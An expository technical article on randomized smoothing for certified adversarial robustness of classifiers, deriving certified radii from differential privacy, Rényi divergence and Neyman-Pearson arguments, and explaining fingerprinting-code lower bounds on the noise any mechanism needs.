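# How much accuracy randomized smoothing must give up to keep outputs stable: lower bounds from Rényi divergence and differential privacy

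## How adding noise certifies a stable output

Randomized smoothing makes a machine-learning model's output provably stable under small changes to its input. It makes many copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the model on them and returns the most frequent answer. Two inputs that are close together produce nearly the same distribution of noisy copies, so an answer that is clearly the most frequent for one must also be the most frequent for the other. A theorem specifies how close the inputs must be for this to hold. The method works with any model of any size, but the noise wipes out part of the input along with the unwanted change. Researchers have tried to establish how much noise any such scheme must use, often with theory borrowed from the study of data privacy.

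### Small changes, and what counts as small

Randomized smoothing is meant to defend against adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input that an attacker chooses to make a model answer wrongly and that are too small for a person to notice. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a small sticker on a stop sign that leads a self-driving car to read it as a yield sign. Many early defences were tested only by experiment, and stronger attacks later broke most of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness because the search may have missed a better perturbation. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a stated set changes the answer.

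Such a proof needs an exact meaning for "small". An image that consists of d numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, is a point in d-dimensional space, and a change to it is a vector v with coordinates v₁ to v_d. The ℓp norm measures the size of that change:

$$\|v\|_p = \left(|v_1|^p + \dots + |v_d|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

For p = 2, the ℓp norm is ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest coordinate has more influence on the norm, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. The ℓp ball of radius r around an input x contains every input x′ whose difference from x has ℓp norm at most r. Neither the ℓ2 nor the ℓ∞ norm captures what people see as similar, but with either one, the radius sets an explicit limit on how far an attacker can change the input.

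Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps of brightness. On that scale, an ℓ2 change of length 1 can move one pixel by all 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). A change that moves every coordinate by r has ℓ∞ norm r but ℓ2 norm r√d, so the gap between the two norms grows with the dimension d. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528, and √d is about 388. If a proof covers the ℓ2 ball of radius 1 around such an image, the largest ℓ∞ ball it covers has radius 1/388, or about two thirds of one brightness step.

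### The vote

Smoothing starts from a base classifier f, an ordinary model that sorts inputs into k classes. To classify an input x, it adds a noise vector z, whose d coordinates are independent normal variables with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and records the class that f assigns to x + z. As this is repeated with fresh noise, the share of draws assigned to each class approaches a fixed probability. In decreasing order, these probabilities are p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ p_k. The smoothed classifier returns the class with probability p₁, and p₂ is the probability of the runner-up. The step that turns x into the random vector x + z is a simple example of a randomized mechanism M, a procedure that takes an input and produces a random output.

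Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a neural network, so people estimate it from samples. Cohen and colleagues first run 100 noisy copies to guess the winner. They then run 100,000 fresh copies to put a lower confidence limit on the winner's probability, and they assign all the remaining probability to the runner-up. If the limit does not exceed one half, the algorithm abstains. Otherwise it returns a class and a radius, with at most a 0.1% chance that the radius is wrong. The number of samples limits the radius one can prove. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, the lower limit on p₁ is only about 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ under the best known formula. *RRISE* (2026), which proposes an estimator that needs less computation, puts the time to certify 50,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, at more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

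A class's probability must be calculated over all the noisy copies, including any that the system discards before the vote. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) considers a system that discards nine out of ten copies. A class that wins 90% of the remaining copies may then hold only 0.09 of the total probability, and using 0.9 in the usual formula can give a radius within which the answer changes.

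An input's certified radius is a distance within which changes to the input provably leave the smoothed classifier's answer the same. The radius does not measure whether that answer is correct, since a classifier that always returned "cat" would have an infinite radius at every input. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a radius r, which is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

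### Pixels in place of records

The first proof that this works came from differential privacy, a theory about publishing statistics without exposing the people in the data. Its central definition compares two datasets that differ in one person's record. A randomized mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two such datasets x and x′ and any set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(x)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S] + \delta$$

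When ε and δ are small, the output reveals little about whether any one record was in the data. But the inequality does not require x to be a dataset. Mironov (2017) notes in *Rényi Differential Privacy* that the meaning of "adjacent" inputs depends on the domain. Lecuyer and colleagues took the input to be an image and called two images adjacent when they are within a chosen norm distance r of each other. They named the resulting guarantee PixelDP.

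The step from privacy to a stable answer takes three lines. Suppose the mechanism together with the base classifier satisfies the inequality for all pairs within distance r. Then at any x′ in the ball the old winner keeps a probability of at least e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ), and no other class rises above e^ε·p₂ + δ. The winner stays in front whenever the first quantity exceeds the second, which rearranges to

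$$p_1 > e^{2\varepsilon} p_2 + (1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta$$

Lecuyer and colleagues took their Gaussian noise level from the privacy literature. Noise with standard deviation σ = r·√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε is enough for (ε, δ)-PixelDP in the ℓ2 ball of radius r when ε is at most 1.

This certificate is valid, but its radius is much smaller than the noise can support. Gaussian noise cannot satisfy the definition with δ = 0, because the ratio of the two densities grows without limit in the tail. Instead, it satisfies the definition for a curve of (ε, δ) pairs, and Mironov argues that choosing a single pair discards information about how the mechanism behaves. A more informative measure of the distance between the two noise distributions gives a larger radius from the same vote.

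### Rényi divergence, and why the network drops out

The summary that Mironov proposed for privacy, and that Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, used for classifiers, is the Rényi divergence. For distributions with densities P and Q and an order α > 1 it is

$$D_\alpha(P\|Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\log \int P(z)^{\alpha}\, Q(z)^{1-\alpha}\, dz$$

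The divergence is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. It never decreases as α rises, because higher orders give more weight to outcomes that are much more likely under P than under Q. As α approaches 1, it becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average under P of the log-ratio of the densities. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the largest log-ratio, and bounding that by ε is equivalent to differential privacy with δ = 0. D_α(P‖Q) and D_α(Q‖P) generally differ.

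One property carries most of the weight in what follows. Apply any function f to the output of both distributions, and the divergence between the results is no larger than the divergence between the originals:

$$D_\alpha\big(f(P)\,\|\,f(Q)\big) \le D_\alpha(P\|Q)$$

Processing two random variables in the same way cannot increase the Rényi divergence between their distributions. Privacy researchers call this the post-processing property, and information theorists call it the data-processing inequality. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves it, along with a theorem that shows why to expect it. If we divide the outcome space into finitely many regions and record only which region each outcome falls in, we can compute the divergence between the two distributions over regions. The full divergence is the supremum of these values over all such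 divisions. A classifier with k classes divides the input space into k regions, so the divergence between the distributions of its predicted class under noise at x and x′ cannot exceed the divergence between the noisy inputs.

One can study the noise and ignore the network because the base classifier, however many layers it has, is a function applied to x + z after the noise is added. Any bound on the divergence between the distributions of x + z and x′ + z therefore also holds for the distributions of predicted classes, whatever the classifier. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that the smoothing bound involves only the class probability, the noise level and the radius, and neither the architecture nor the particular input.

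For Gaussian noise the divergence has a simple closed form. Take one coordinate first, with means a and b and common standard deviation σ. The exponent of P^α·Q^(1−α) is −[α(z − a)² + (1 − α)(z − b)²]/(2σ²). Completing the square turns the bracket into (z − m)² + α(1 − α)(a − b)², where m = αa + (1 − α)b. The part with z integrates to 1 along with the normalising constant, which leaves a factor exp(α(α − 1)(a − b)²/(2σ²)). Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives α(a − b)²/(2σ²). Divergences of independent coordinates add up, so for two inputs at Euclidean distance r

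$$D_\alpha\big(N(x,\sigma^2 I)\,\|\,N(x',\sigma^2 I)\big) = \frac{\alpha\, r^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

This formula depends on the dimension d only through r. The divergence is proportional to the order α, so D_α/α equals r²/(2σ²) for every α. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) uses such a bound, linear in α, to define zero-concentrated differential privacy. The 2020 noise bounds for image classifiers use the largest value of the same ratio, called the maximal relative Rényi divergence.

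### How far the class shares must move

An upper limit on how far the votes can drift is half of a certificate. The other half is a lower limit on how far they must drift before the winner changes. Let P = (p₁, …, p_k) be the class shares at x, and let Q be any other set of shares in which the top class is a different one. Li and colleagues proved that

$$D_\alpha(Q\|P) \ge -\log\left(1 - p_1 - p_2 + 2m\right), \qquad m^{1-\alpha} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_1^{1-\alpha} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_2^{1-\alpha}$$

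The quantity m is a kind of average of p₁ and p₂ that leans towards the smaller of the two. The bound comes from finding the Q closest to P in which the winner no longer leads. In that Q, the winner and the runner-up tie, each with probability q. Together they contribute q^α(p₁^(1−α) + p₂^(1−α)) = 2·q^α·m^(1−α) to the sum inside the divergence, the same as two classes that each started with probability m. With these two replaced by m, the starting weights add up to W = 1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2m. With no other constraints, the closest Q is proportional to these weights, so q = m/W, every other class gets p_i/W, and the divergence is −log W. A tie with a lower-ranked class would give a larger divergence, because W shrinks as the rival's starting probability falls.

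The published proof in the appendix of Li and colleagues has two errors that don't affect the lemma: the sign of the factor 1/(α − 1) is reversed, and the normaliser has a minus instead of a plus before 2m. Cohen and colleagues, and Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2020) in *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness*, both restate the lemma with the distributions swapped, putting D_α(P‖Q) on the left, which makes it false. With P = (0.99, 0.01), Q = (½, ½) and α = 2, the swapped divergence is 0.67, while the right-hand side is 3.23. The Gaussian certificate is still correct because the divergence between the two Gaussians it compares is the same in both directions.

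Now the halves fit together. By post-processing, moving the input by r shifts the class shares by a divergence of at most αr²/(2σ²). If that is less than −log W, the top class cannot have changed. The argument holds at every order separately, and W changes with the order, so one is free to use whichever order gives the longest radius:

$$r^2 = 2\sigma^2\,\sup_{\alpha>1}\,\frac{-\log W}{\alpha}$$

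Cohen and colleagues reached a longer radius by dropping divergences and comparing the two Gaussians directly:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

Here Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The proof looks for the worst base classifier consistent with the observed vote. Among all classifiers that give the top class probability p₁ at x, this is the one that gives it the least probability at x + v. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which describes the best way to tell two distributions apart, the worst classifier splits the space according to the ratio of the noise densities centered at x and x + v. For two Gaussians of equal variance, that ratio depends only on the position along v, so the worst classifier's decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to v. This classifier gives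 the top class probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖v‖/σ) at x + v.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) derives the same radius, R, from a bound on slopes. It expresses each class probability as a number of standard deviations. Under Gaussian smoothing, that number can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the base classifier. This limits how fast the top class's value can fall and the runner-up's can rise, so the two cannot meet before distance R.

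The radius R of Cohen and colleagues is also the largest that can be certified from p₁ and p₂ alone. For any perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with flat boundaries that produces the same p₁ and p₂ at x but whose smoothed answer changes under that perturbation.

### One vote, three radii

Suppose a classifier assigns 99% of the noisy copies of an input to the top class and the remaining 1% to the runner-up. In the radius formula of Cohen and colleagues, Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.326, so R = 2.326σ. For the worst-case classifier, shifting the input by σ can reduce the top class's share to 91%, and shifting it by 2σ can reduce it to 63%. At 2.326σ, the two classes can be tied.

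For the Rényi radius, p₁ + p₂ = 1, so W is 2m and the closest distribution with a new winner is an even split. At order 1.4, raising 0.99 and 0.01 to the power −0.4 gives 1.004 and 6.310, whose average is 3.657. Raising that average to the power 1/(−0.4) = −2.5 gives m = 0.0391. Then −log(2m) = 2.548, and r² = (2/1.4) × 2.548σ² = 3.64σ², so r = 1.908σ. No other order gives a noticeably larger radius. Order 2 and the limit at order 1 both give 1.797σ, and by order 5 the radius falls to 1.22σ.

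The PixelDP condition gives its largest radius at ε = 1, the highest value its noise formula allows. It then permits any δ below 0.246, which gives a radius of up to 0.555σ.

| Certificate | Radius at 99% against 1% | σ needed for a radius of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDP, Lecuyer and colleagues | 0.555σ | 1.80 |
| Rényi divergence, Li and colleagues | 1.908σ | 0.52 |
| Neyman-Pearson, Cohen and colleagues | 2.326σ | 0.43 |

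All three rows describe the same smoothed classifier, which is stable at least up to the radius in the last row. The Rényi radius is 18% smaller. At a distance of 2.326σ, the two noise distributions have a divergence of 3.79 at order 1.4. Changing the vote from 99–1 to an even split takes only 2.55, so the Rényi argument cannot rule out an even split at somewhat shorter distances. The worst classifier still needs the full 2.326σ to reach one, because reporting only a class discards about a third of the divergence. The post-processing property guarantees that the divergence does not grow, but it does not account for this loss.

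*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) finds that certificates from (ε, δ) or Rényi privacy are weaker than those from hypothesis testing. It also shows that the complete curve of (ε, δ) pairs contains the same information as the hypothesis test, so the gap comes from reducing the curve to a few numbers rather than from privacy theory itself.

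The looser Rényi certificate is still used in theory because it is easier to adapt to other noise and norms. Li and colleagues note that the analysis of Cohen and colleagues requires noise that is the same in all directions and is hard to extend to other norms. The Rényi certificate requires only a formula for the divergence of the noise. For example, with Laplace noise of scale λ, the same steps with α taken to infinity certify an ℓ1 radius of −λ·log(1 − p₁ + p₂), which is known to be tight for two classes.

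### How little noise is enough

Every radius above is proportional to σ when p₁ and p₂ are fixed, but raising σ also changes the vote. The base classifier misreads more of the noisy copies, p₁ and p₂ move closer together, and past some point the radius shrinks. That point depends on how much redundancy the input has. Cohen and colleagues argue that, because averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise, an image at twice the resolution can take twice the σ, return the same vote and have twice the certified ℓ2 radius. If an input has no such redundancy, averaging can't recover the information that the noise destroys.

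The right-hand column of the table gives amounts of Gaussian noise that are sufficient but may not be necessary. Another distribution, perhaps one shaped to the ℓ∞ ball, might certify the same change while preserving more of the input, and analyzing the Gaussian formula cannot rule this out. A lower bound must hold for every mechanism. Because of post-processing, we can set the classifier aside and study only the randomized mechanism M. The problem is then to find how small the noise can be, for a given norm, radius r and budget ε, if the divergence between M(x) and M(x′) must be at most ε whenever x and x′ are within distance r of each other.

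## The privacy theorem behind the bounds: publishing column averages

Privacy researchers had already proved lower bounds that hold for every mechanism whose input is a table of personal records instead of an image. In the standard problem, n people each answer d yes/no questions, and a statistician wants to publish the share of people who said yes to each question. The answers form an n × d table of zeros and ones, and the shares are its column averages, also called one-way marginals. Exact averages can expose a person's answers, because anyone who knows the other n − 1 rows can subtract them from the column totals. The statistician therefore publishes the output of a randomized mechanism M, which must satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy when any one row changes. The reconstruction error τ is the expected ℓ∞ distance between the published and true averages.

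Changing one row moves each average by at most 1/n, so the vector of averages moves by at most 1/n in ℓ∞ norm but by as much as √d/n in Euclidean norm. The Gaussian mechanism adds the same independent normal noise as randomized smoothing. Its noise must scale with the Euclidean distance, so σ is of order √(d log(1/δ))/(εn). More records mean less noise, so privacy papers usually report the sample complexity, the number of records needed to reach a given error.

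### The theorem and its conditions

Steinke and Ullman (2015), in *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy*, proved that any (ε, δ)-differentially private mechanism with error τ needs

$$n \ge c\,\frac{\sqrt{d\,\log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon\,\tau}$$

records, where c is a positive constant. The theorem has four conditions:

- ε is at most a constant.
- τ is at most 1/10 when yes and no are coded as +1 and −1, as Steinke and Ullman do. For zeros and ones this is 1/20.
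- δ lies between 2^(−Ω(n)) and 1/n^(1+Ω(1)), where Ω hides positive constants. It must be smaller than 1/n by some power of n, but no smaller than exponential in −n.
- n is sufficiently large.

The upper limit on δ is needed because publishing one randomly chosen person's row in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so a δ that large permits plain disclosure. The lower limit is needed because the right-hand side grows without bound as δ shrinks, but some mechanisms with δ = 0 need only about d/(ετ) records, so the inequality must fail when δ is small enough.

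The theorem assumes only that the average error over the columns is at most τ. The largest error is at least the average, so the bound also holds for the ℓ∞ error.

### How accurate answers expose a member

The proof relies on fingerprinting codes, which Boneh and Shaw invented to trace pirated digital content. The seller hides a different string of bits in each customer's copy. Several customers may combine their copies to make a pirate copy, but it must keep any bit that is the same in all their strings. With a good code, the seller can identify at least one pirate from the pirate copy's string and will almost never accuse an innocent customer.

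*Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (Bun, Ullman and Vadhan, 2018; first version 2014) turned these codes into an attack on private statistics. Privacy must hold for every dataset, so the attacker may choose one whose rows are codewords. Suppose each published average is within 1/3 of the true one. If everyone has a 1 in some column, the published average rounds to 1, and if everyone has a 0, it rounds to 0. The rounded averages therefore satisfy the rule for pirate copies, and the tracing algorithm can identify someone in the dataset.

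In a small example code, Ana, Ben and Cleo have 400 columns of four types, in an order that only the attacker knows. The last column of the table shows how many of the published averages might round to 1.

| Number of columns | Ana | Ben | Cleo | True average | Published averages that round to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 90 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 15 |
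| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An accurate mechanism must have 100 in the first row and 0 in the last. The largest drop, from 90 to 15, is between two types that differ only in Ben's bit. If Ben's row had been all zeros, these two types would have been identical, and the mechanism's 105 high answers would have split between them by chance, with a typical difference of about 7. A difference of 75 therefore reveals that Ben's real row was in the data. Choosing other values for the middle rows can't prevent this, because a count that falls from 100 to 0 in three steps must drop by at least 34 in one of them.

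This code uses too many columns to give the best bound. With n people and m columns of each type, at least one drop is m/n or larger, while chance differences are about √m. Tracing therefore works only if m is well above n², which puts d well above n³. This proves only that n must be at least of order d^(1/3).

Tardos found a code that needs only about n² columns. For each column, the attacker draws a probability p, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each person a 1 with probability p. After rounding the published averages, the attacker computes a score for each person by adding up, over the columns whose average rounds to 1,

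$$+\sqrt{(1-p)/p}\ \text{ if the person has a 1,}\qquad -\sqrt{p/(1-p)}\ \text{ if the person has a 0.}$$

For someone outside the dataset, whose bits don't affect the answers, each term has mean 0 and variance 1, so the total score is typically no larger than √d. Members score higher because in a column where every member has a 1, an accurate answer must round to 1, which raises all their scores. With the code length that Bun and colleagues use, Tardos's analysis shows that the members' scores almost certainly add up to at least d/5. Some member then scores at least d/(5n), which exceeds √d once d is larger than 25n². Increasing d by a further logarithmic factor makes false accusations rare.

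Tracing is post-processing, so its result must be as private as the averages. But the tracer accuses a particular member with probability of order 1/n, and replacing that person's row lowers the probability to ξ. The privacy inequality would require 1/n, up to a constant, to be at most e^ε·ξ + δ, which is false when ξ and δ are far below 1/n. An accurate private mechanism therefore needs at least √d records, up to logarithmic factors.

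### Copying rows

Steinke and Ullman gained the factor √log(1/δ) by copying rows. They take a mechanism for n records and give it the data of n/k people, with each person's row copied k times. The averages stay the same, but replacing one person now changes k rows, so the privacy guarantee weakens from (ε, δ) to (kε, roughly e^(kε)·δ). For ε = 1, k can be close to log(1/(nδ)) before the guarantee becomes too weak for the tracing argument. A code for n/k people needs d of order (n/k)²·log(1/δ). With k of order log(1/δ), an accurate mechanism can therefore handle at most about n²/log(1/δ) columns, which is the theorem for ε = 1 and τ = 1/10.

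The conditions on δ come from this step. When k does not divide n, the leftover rows are filled with ones, which shifts the averages by an amount proportional to k/n. The proof requires k ≤ n/200 to keep this shift small, which leads to δ ≥ e^(−n/200). The upper limit on δ ensures that log(1/(nδ)) is a fixed fraction of log(1/δ).

The factor 1/τ comes from padding. Suppose a mechanism has error τ on m records. To apply it to a smaller dataset of n records, one can add m − n copies of a publicly known row, run the mechanism and subtract the known part. Bun and colleagues show that this multiplies the error by m/n, so a bound at constant error becomes one that grows as 1/τ.

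Many later proofs replace the code with a fingerprinting lemma, an inequality showing that an accurate algorithm's output must be correlated with its data. *On Traceability in $\ell_p$ Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) proves a version for data vectors that are mostly zeros. *Keeping a Secret Requires a Good Memory* (2026) starts from column averages to bound how much memory a private algorithm needs. *Differentially Private Continual Release with Relative Error* (2026) shows that an algorithm that privately tracks the largest column sum over time could also publish column averages, so the known accuracy limits for averages also apply to it. These results extend the argument to new tasks but leave the √d rate for column averages unchanged.

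### Pure privacy, and a budget that grows with the square

Hardt and Talwar showed in 2010 that pure differential privacy, where δ = 0, requires on the order of d/(ετ) records. Allowing a small δ reduces the factor d to √(d log(1/δ)). For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d = 150,528. With ε = 1, τ = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the two expressions give about 1.5 million and 18,600 records, ignoring constants.

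Steinke and Ullman give a short proof of the pure bound that shows why it differs from the approximate one. They compare a dataset of n copies of a random row x with one of n copies of another random row x′. If the mechanism is accurate, its output on the first dataset is correlated with x with probability above 1/20. On the second dataset, the output is independent of x, so such a correlation has probability at most e^(−d/800). Changing all n rows can raise a probability by a factor of at most e^(nε), so 1/20 < e^(nε − d/800), and n must be at least about d/(800ε). Under approximate privacy, changing the rows one at a time also adds a term of about e^(nε)·δ. Once n exceeds log(1/δ)/ε, this term is above 1 and the comparison gives no information.

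Zero-concentrated differential privacy lies between the two. In *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, a mechanism has this property with budget ρ if, for all datasets x and x′ that differ in one row and all orders α > 1,

$$D_\alpha\big(M(x)\,\|\,M(x')\big) \le \rho\,\alpha$$

Every such mechanism is also (ε, δ)-differentially private for every δ > 0, with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ log(1/δ)). When ρ is small, ε² is about 4ρ·log(1/δ), so √(d log(1/δ))/ε matches √(d/ρ) up to a constant.

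For inputs k steps apart, the budget is k²ρ. Gaussian noise shows why the square appears, since k steps in the same direction multiply the distance by k and the divergence depends on distance squared. The general proof uses a substitute for the triangle inequality, which Rényi divergence does not satisfy. For any distributions P, Q and R and any k > 1,

$$D_\alpha(P\|Q) \le \frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\,D_\theta(P\|R) + D_\beta(R\|Q), \qquad \text{where } \beta = k\alpha \text{ and } \theta = \frac{\beta-1}{k-1}$$

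Let R be the output for an input that is k − 1 steps from the first and one step from the last. If the Rényi divergence across k − 1 steps is at most (k − 1)²ρ times the order, the first term is at most k(k − 1)ρα. The second is at most kρα, so the sum is at most k²ρα. Using R as an intermediate raises the orders on the right, so the proof needs a bound that is linear in α at every order.

The group property gives a lower bound without a fingerprinting code or δ. Suppose the dataset is n copies of one random row of d bits. Any two such datasets are at most n steps apart, so the divergence between their outputs at order 1 is at most n²ρ. The output therefore contains at most n²ρ units of information about the row. Accurate averages reveal most of these bits, so n must be at least of order √(d/ρ).

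### Mechanisms that match the bound

Gaussian noise matches the theorem for the average error but not for the largest. The largest of d independent normal variables is about σ√(2 log d), which is 4.9σ for the image above. For some years, researchers did not know whether this extra factor of order √log d was necessary.

Steinke and Ullman showed that it is not. For pure privacy, they draw a random radius R and then a noise vector uniformly from the cube [−R, R]^d, which removes a factor of log d compared with independent Laplace noise. For approximate privacy, they first add Gaussian noise and then correct the few answers with large errors. The correction uses the sparse vector technique, which compares each error with a noisy threshold and uses most of its privacy budget on the errors above the threshold. This leaves a factor of √(log log d).

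Ganesh and Zhao (2020), in *Privately Answering Counting Queries with Generalized Gaussian Mechanisms*, replaced the normal density with one proportional to exp(−(‖z‖_p/σ)^p). When p is above 2, this density has thinner tails than the Gaussian. With p of about log log d, independent noise alone matches the error of Steinke and Ullman's method. Adding the correction step reduces the extra factor to √(log log log d).

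Two papers removed the last factor within weeks of each other. In *A bounded-noise mechanism for differential privacy*, Dagan and Kur (2020) add independent noise to each average. The noise never exceeds a fixed R of order √(d log(1/δ))/(εn) in magnitude, so the error bound holds with certainty. One suitable density on [−R, R] is proportional to exp(−1/(1 − (z/R)²)²), which falls smoothly to zero at both ends. In their calculations for ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the mechanism's 95th-percentile error equals that of Gaussian noise for 1,000 averages and is 29% lower for a million. Their best density works for δ down to slightly above e^(−d).

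*On Avoiding the Union Bound When Answering Multiple Differentially Private Queries* (Ghazi, Kumar and Manurangsi, 2020) covers every δ up to one half, but its error bound holds only in expectation and with high probability. Its algorithm applies the correction repeatedly and in random order. If a fraction γ of the answers are bad, one of them probably appears within the first few multiples of 1/γ answers, so the threshold needs a margin of order log(1/γ) instead of log d.

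| Mechanism | Noise | Largest error as a multiple of √(d log(1/δ))/(εn) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Independent normal | √(log d) |
| Steinke and Ullman | Normal, then corrected | √(log log d) |
| Ganesh and Zhao | Generalized Gaussian, then corrected | √(log log log d) |
| Dagan and Kur | Independent and bounded | Constant |
| Ghazi and colleagues | Laplace, corrected repeatedly | Constant |

Bounded noise cannot give guarantees based on Rényi divergence. Suppose the noise in one coordinate lies between −R and R, and the input shifts by s. Let P and Q be the output densities before and after the shift. In a strip of width s at one end, P is positive and Q is zero, so P^α·Q^(1−α) is infinite for every order α > 1. The divergence is therefore infinite too, even if the strip has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Approximate privacy counts the strip's probability towards δ, and *Concentrated Differential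 Privacy* includes a relaxed definition that also sets aside events of probability δ.

Generalized Gaussian noise with p above 2 has a milder form of the problem. Its density is positive everywhere, so the divergence is finite at each order. But for large α, the main contribution to the integral comes from z near (p − 1)(α − 1)s, which makes the divergence grow like α^(p−1). The ratio D_α/α is therefore unbounded, and the noise does not satisfy zero-concentrated differential privacy for any ρ.

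The sparse vector corrections avoid both difficulties. Their steps satisfy pure differential privacy, and a pure guarantee of ε implies a zero-concentrated one with ρ = ε²/2. The √log d factor can therefore be avoided under a Rényi budget too, but with a mechanism that does more than add noise drawn independently of the input.

### A dataset of one record

When n = 1, the table has a single row, its column averages are the row itself, and any two rows are neighbours. The mechanism then publishes a noisy copy of one vector, as randomized smoothing does. The theorem's conditions do not allow n = 1, although putting it into the formula would give τ ≥ c√(d log(1/δ))/ε.

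The upper limit on δ becomes δ ≤ 1, which always holds. The lower limit in the proof becomes δ ≥ e^(−1/200), or about 0.995, which guarantees almost no privacy. For example, a mechanism that publishes the exact record with probability 0.996 and otherwise answers ½ in every column satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.996. Its expected error is 0.002 however large d is. The formula grows with √d, so it is false for this mechanism. The proof also fails at the copying step, which needs a whole number k between 1 and n/200, because such a k exists only if n is at least 200.

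The limit on τ also matters, because even if the theorem held at n = 1, it could only rule out errors below 1/20. No valid lower bound for records of zeros and ones can exceed ½, since answering ½ everywhere is perfectly private and has error ½. The error can grow with √d only when the inputs range much more widely than the change the mechanism must hide.

Other arguments do work for a single record. Steinke and Ullman's bound for pure differential privacy holds for any n, and at n = 1 it implies that an average error of at most 0.45 requires ε to exceed d/800 − 3. The information argument for zero-concentrated differential privacy shows that accurate answers require ρ to be at least of order d.

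For approximate privacy, two inputs are enough. *Private Uniform Language Generation* (2026) uses fingerprinting codes to bound a different task, finding a value between the smallest and largest in a dataset, and treats n = 1 separately with a direct comparison. The same comparison applies to column averages. Suppose that for each of two different records, the output is within less than ½ of the truth in every column with probability at least 1 − η. No output can be that close to both records, so privacy requires

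$$1-\eta \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\eta + \delta$$

For ε = 1 and a negligible δ, η must be at least 0.27 and the expected error at least 0.13. These bounds hold even for d = 1 and do not increase with d.

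## The 2020 noise bounds for image classifiers

In May 2020, Zheng and colleagues posted a paper that applies the privacy bound on column averages to randomized smoothing. Its revised version, *Towards Assessment of Randomized Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (2020), argues that earlier work assumed Gaussian noise was a good choice for ℓ2 certificates without checking whether another distribution would need less noise. For the ℓ∞ norm, it was unclear whether any noise would work for large images. The paper proposes a definition of robustness, a score for noise and a lower bound on that score for each norm.

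### Zero-concentrated privacy for images

The definition takes the Rényi divergence between two distributions, divides it by its order and keeps the largest value:

$$D_{MR}(P\|Q) = \max_{\alpha>1}\frac{D_\alpha(P\|Q)}{\alpha}$$

D_MR is the maximal relative Rényi divergence. A mechanism M is D_MR-robust with radius r and budget ε if D_MR(M(x)‖M(x′)) and D_MR(M(x′)‖M(x)) are both at most ε whenever x and x′ are within distance r in the chosen ℓp norm.

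A maximum is at most ε exactly when every term is, so the condition is the same as D_α(M(x)‖M(x′)) ≤ εα at every order α > 1. This inequality defines zero-concentrated differential privacy, with ε in place of ρ, except that neighbours are two images within distance r instead of two datasets that differ in one row. Privacy researchers have since made the same changes. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration for ADMM with (Strongly) Convex Objective Functions* (2023) also divides the divergence by its order and calls the result zero-concentrated divergence. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) extends the privacy definition to general distances between inputs and lets the permitted divergence grow with the square of the distance, whereas D_MR robustness sets a single budget for the whole ball.

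Because the definitions match, the post-processing and group properties also apply here. By the group property, a mechanism with budget ε at radius r has budget k²ε at radius kr.

For additive noise, this implies that the least possible noise grows at least as fast as 1/√ε as the budget ε shrinks. Dividing the noise by k also divides the radius by k, so the smaller noise meets a budget of k²ε at the original radius r. Tightening the budget from k²ε to ε therefore requires at least k times as much noise. The dependence on the dimension d needs a separate argument.

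### From the budget to a certificate

Zheng and colleagues connect their definition to both of the older certificates. They use Mironov's conversion from Rényi to approximate privacy to show that D_MR robustness with parameter ε implies PixelDP. With the best choice of Rényi order, PixelDP's first parameter is ε + 2√(ε log(1/δ)) for every δ > 0, the same as in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* with ε in place of ρ. Conversely, PixelDP implies D_MR robustness only when δ = 0, and bounded noise is a counterexample when δ is positive.

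The link to the Rényi certificate uses the quantity W from the lemma of Li and colleagues. The top class at x stays on top throughout the ball if

$$\varepsilon < \sup_{\alpha>1}\frac{-\log W}{\alpha}$$

For Gaussian noise, ε is r²/(2σ²), and this condition gives the radius that Li and colleagues had found. The paper's version of the lemma swaps the distributions, but this does not invalidate the result, because D_MR robustness limits the divergence in both directions.

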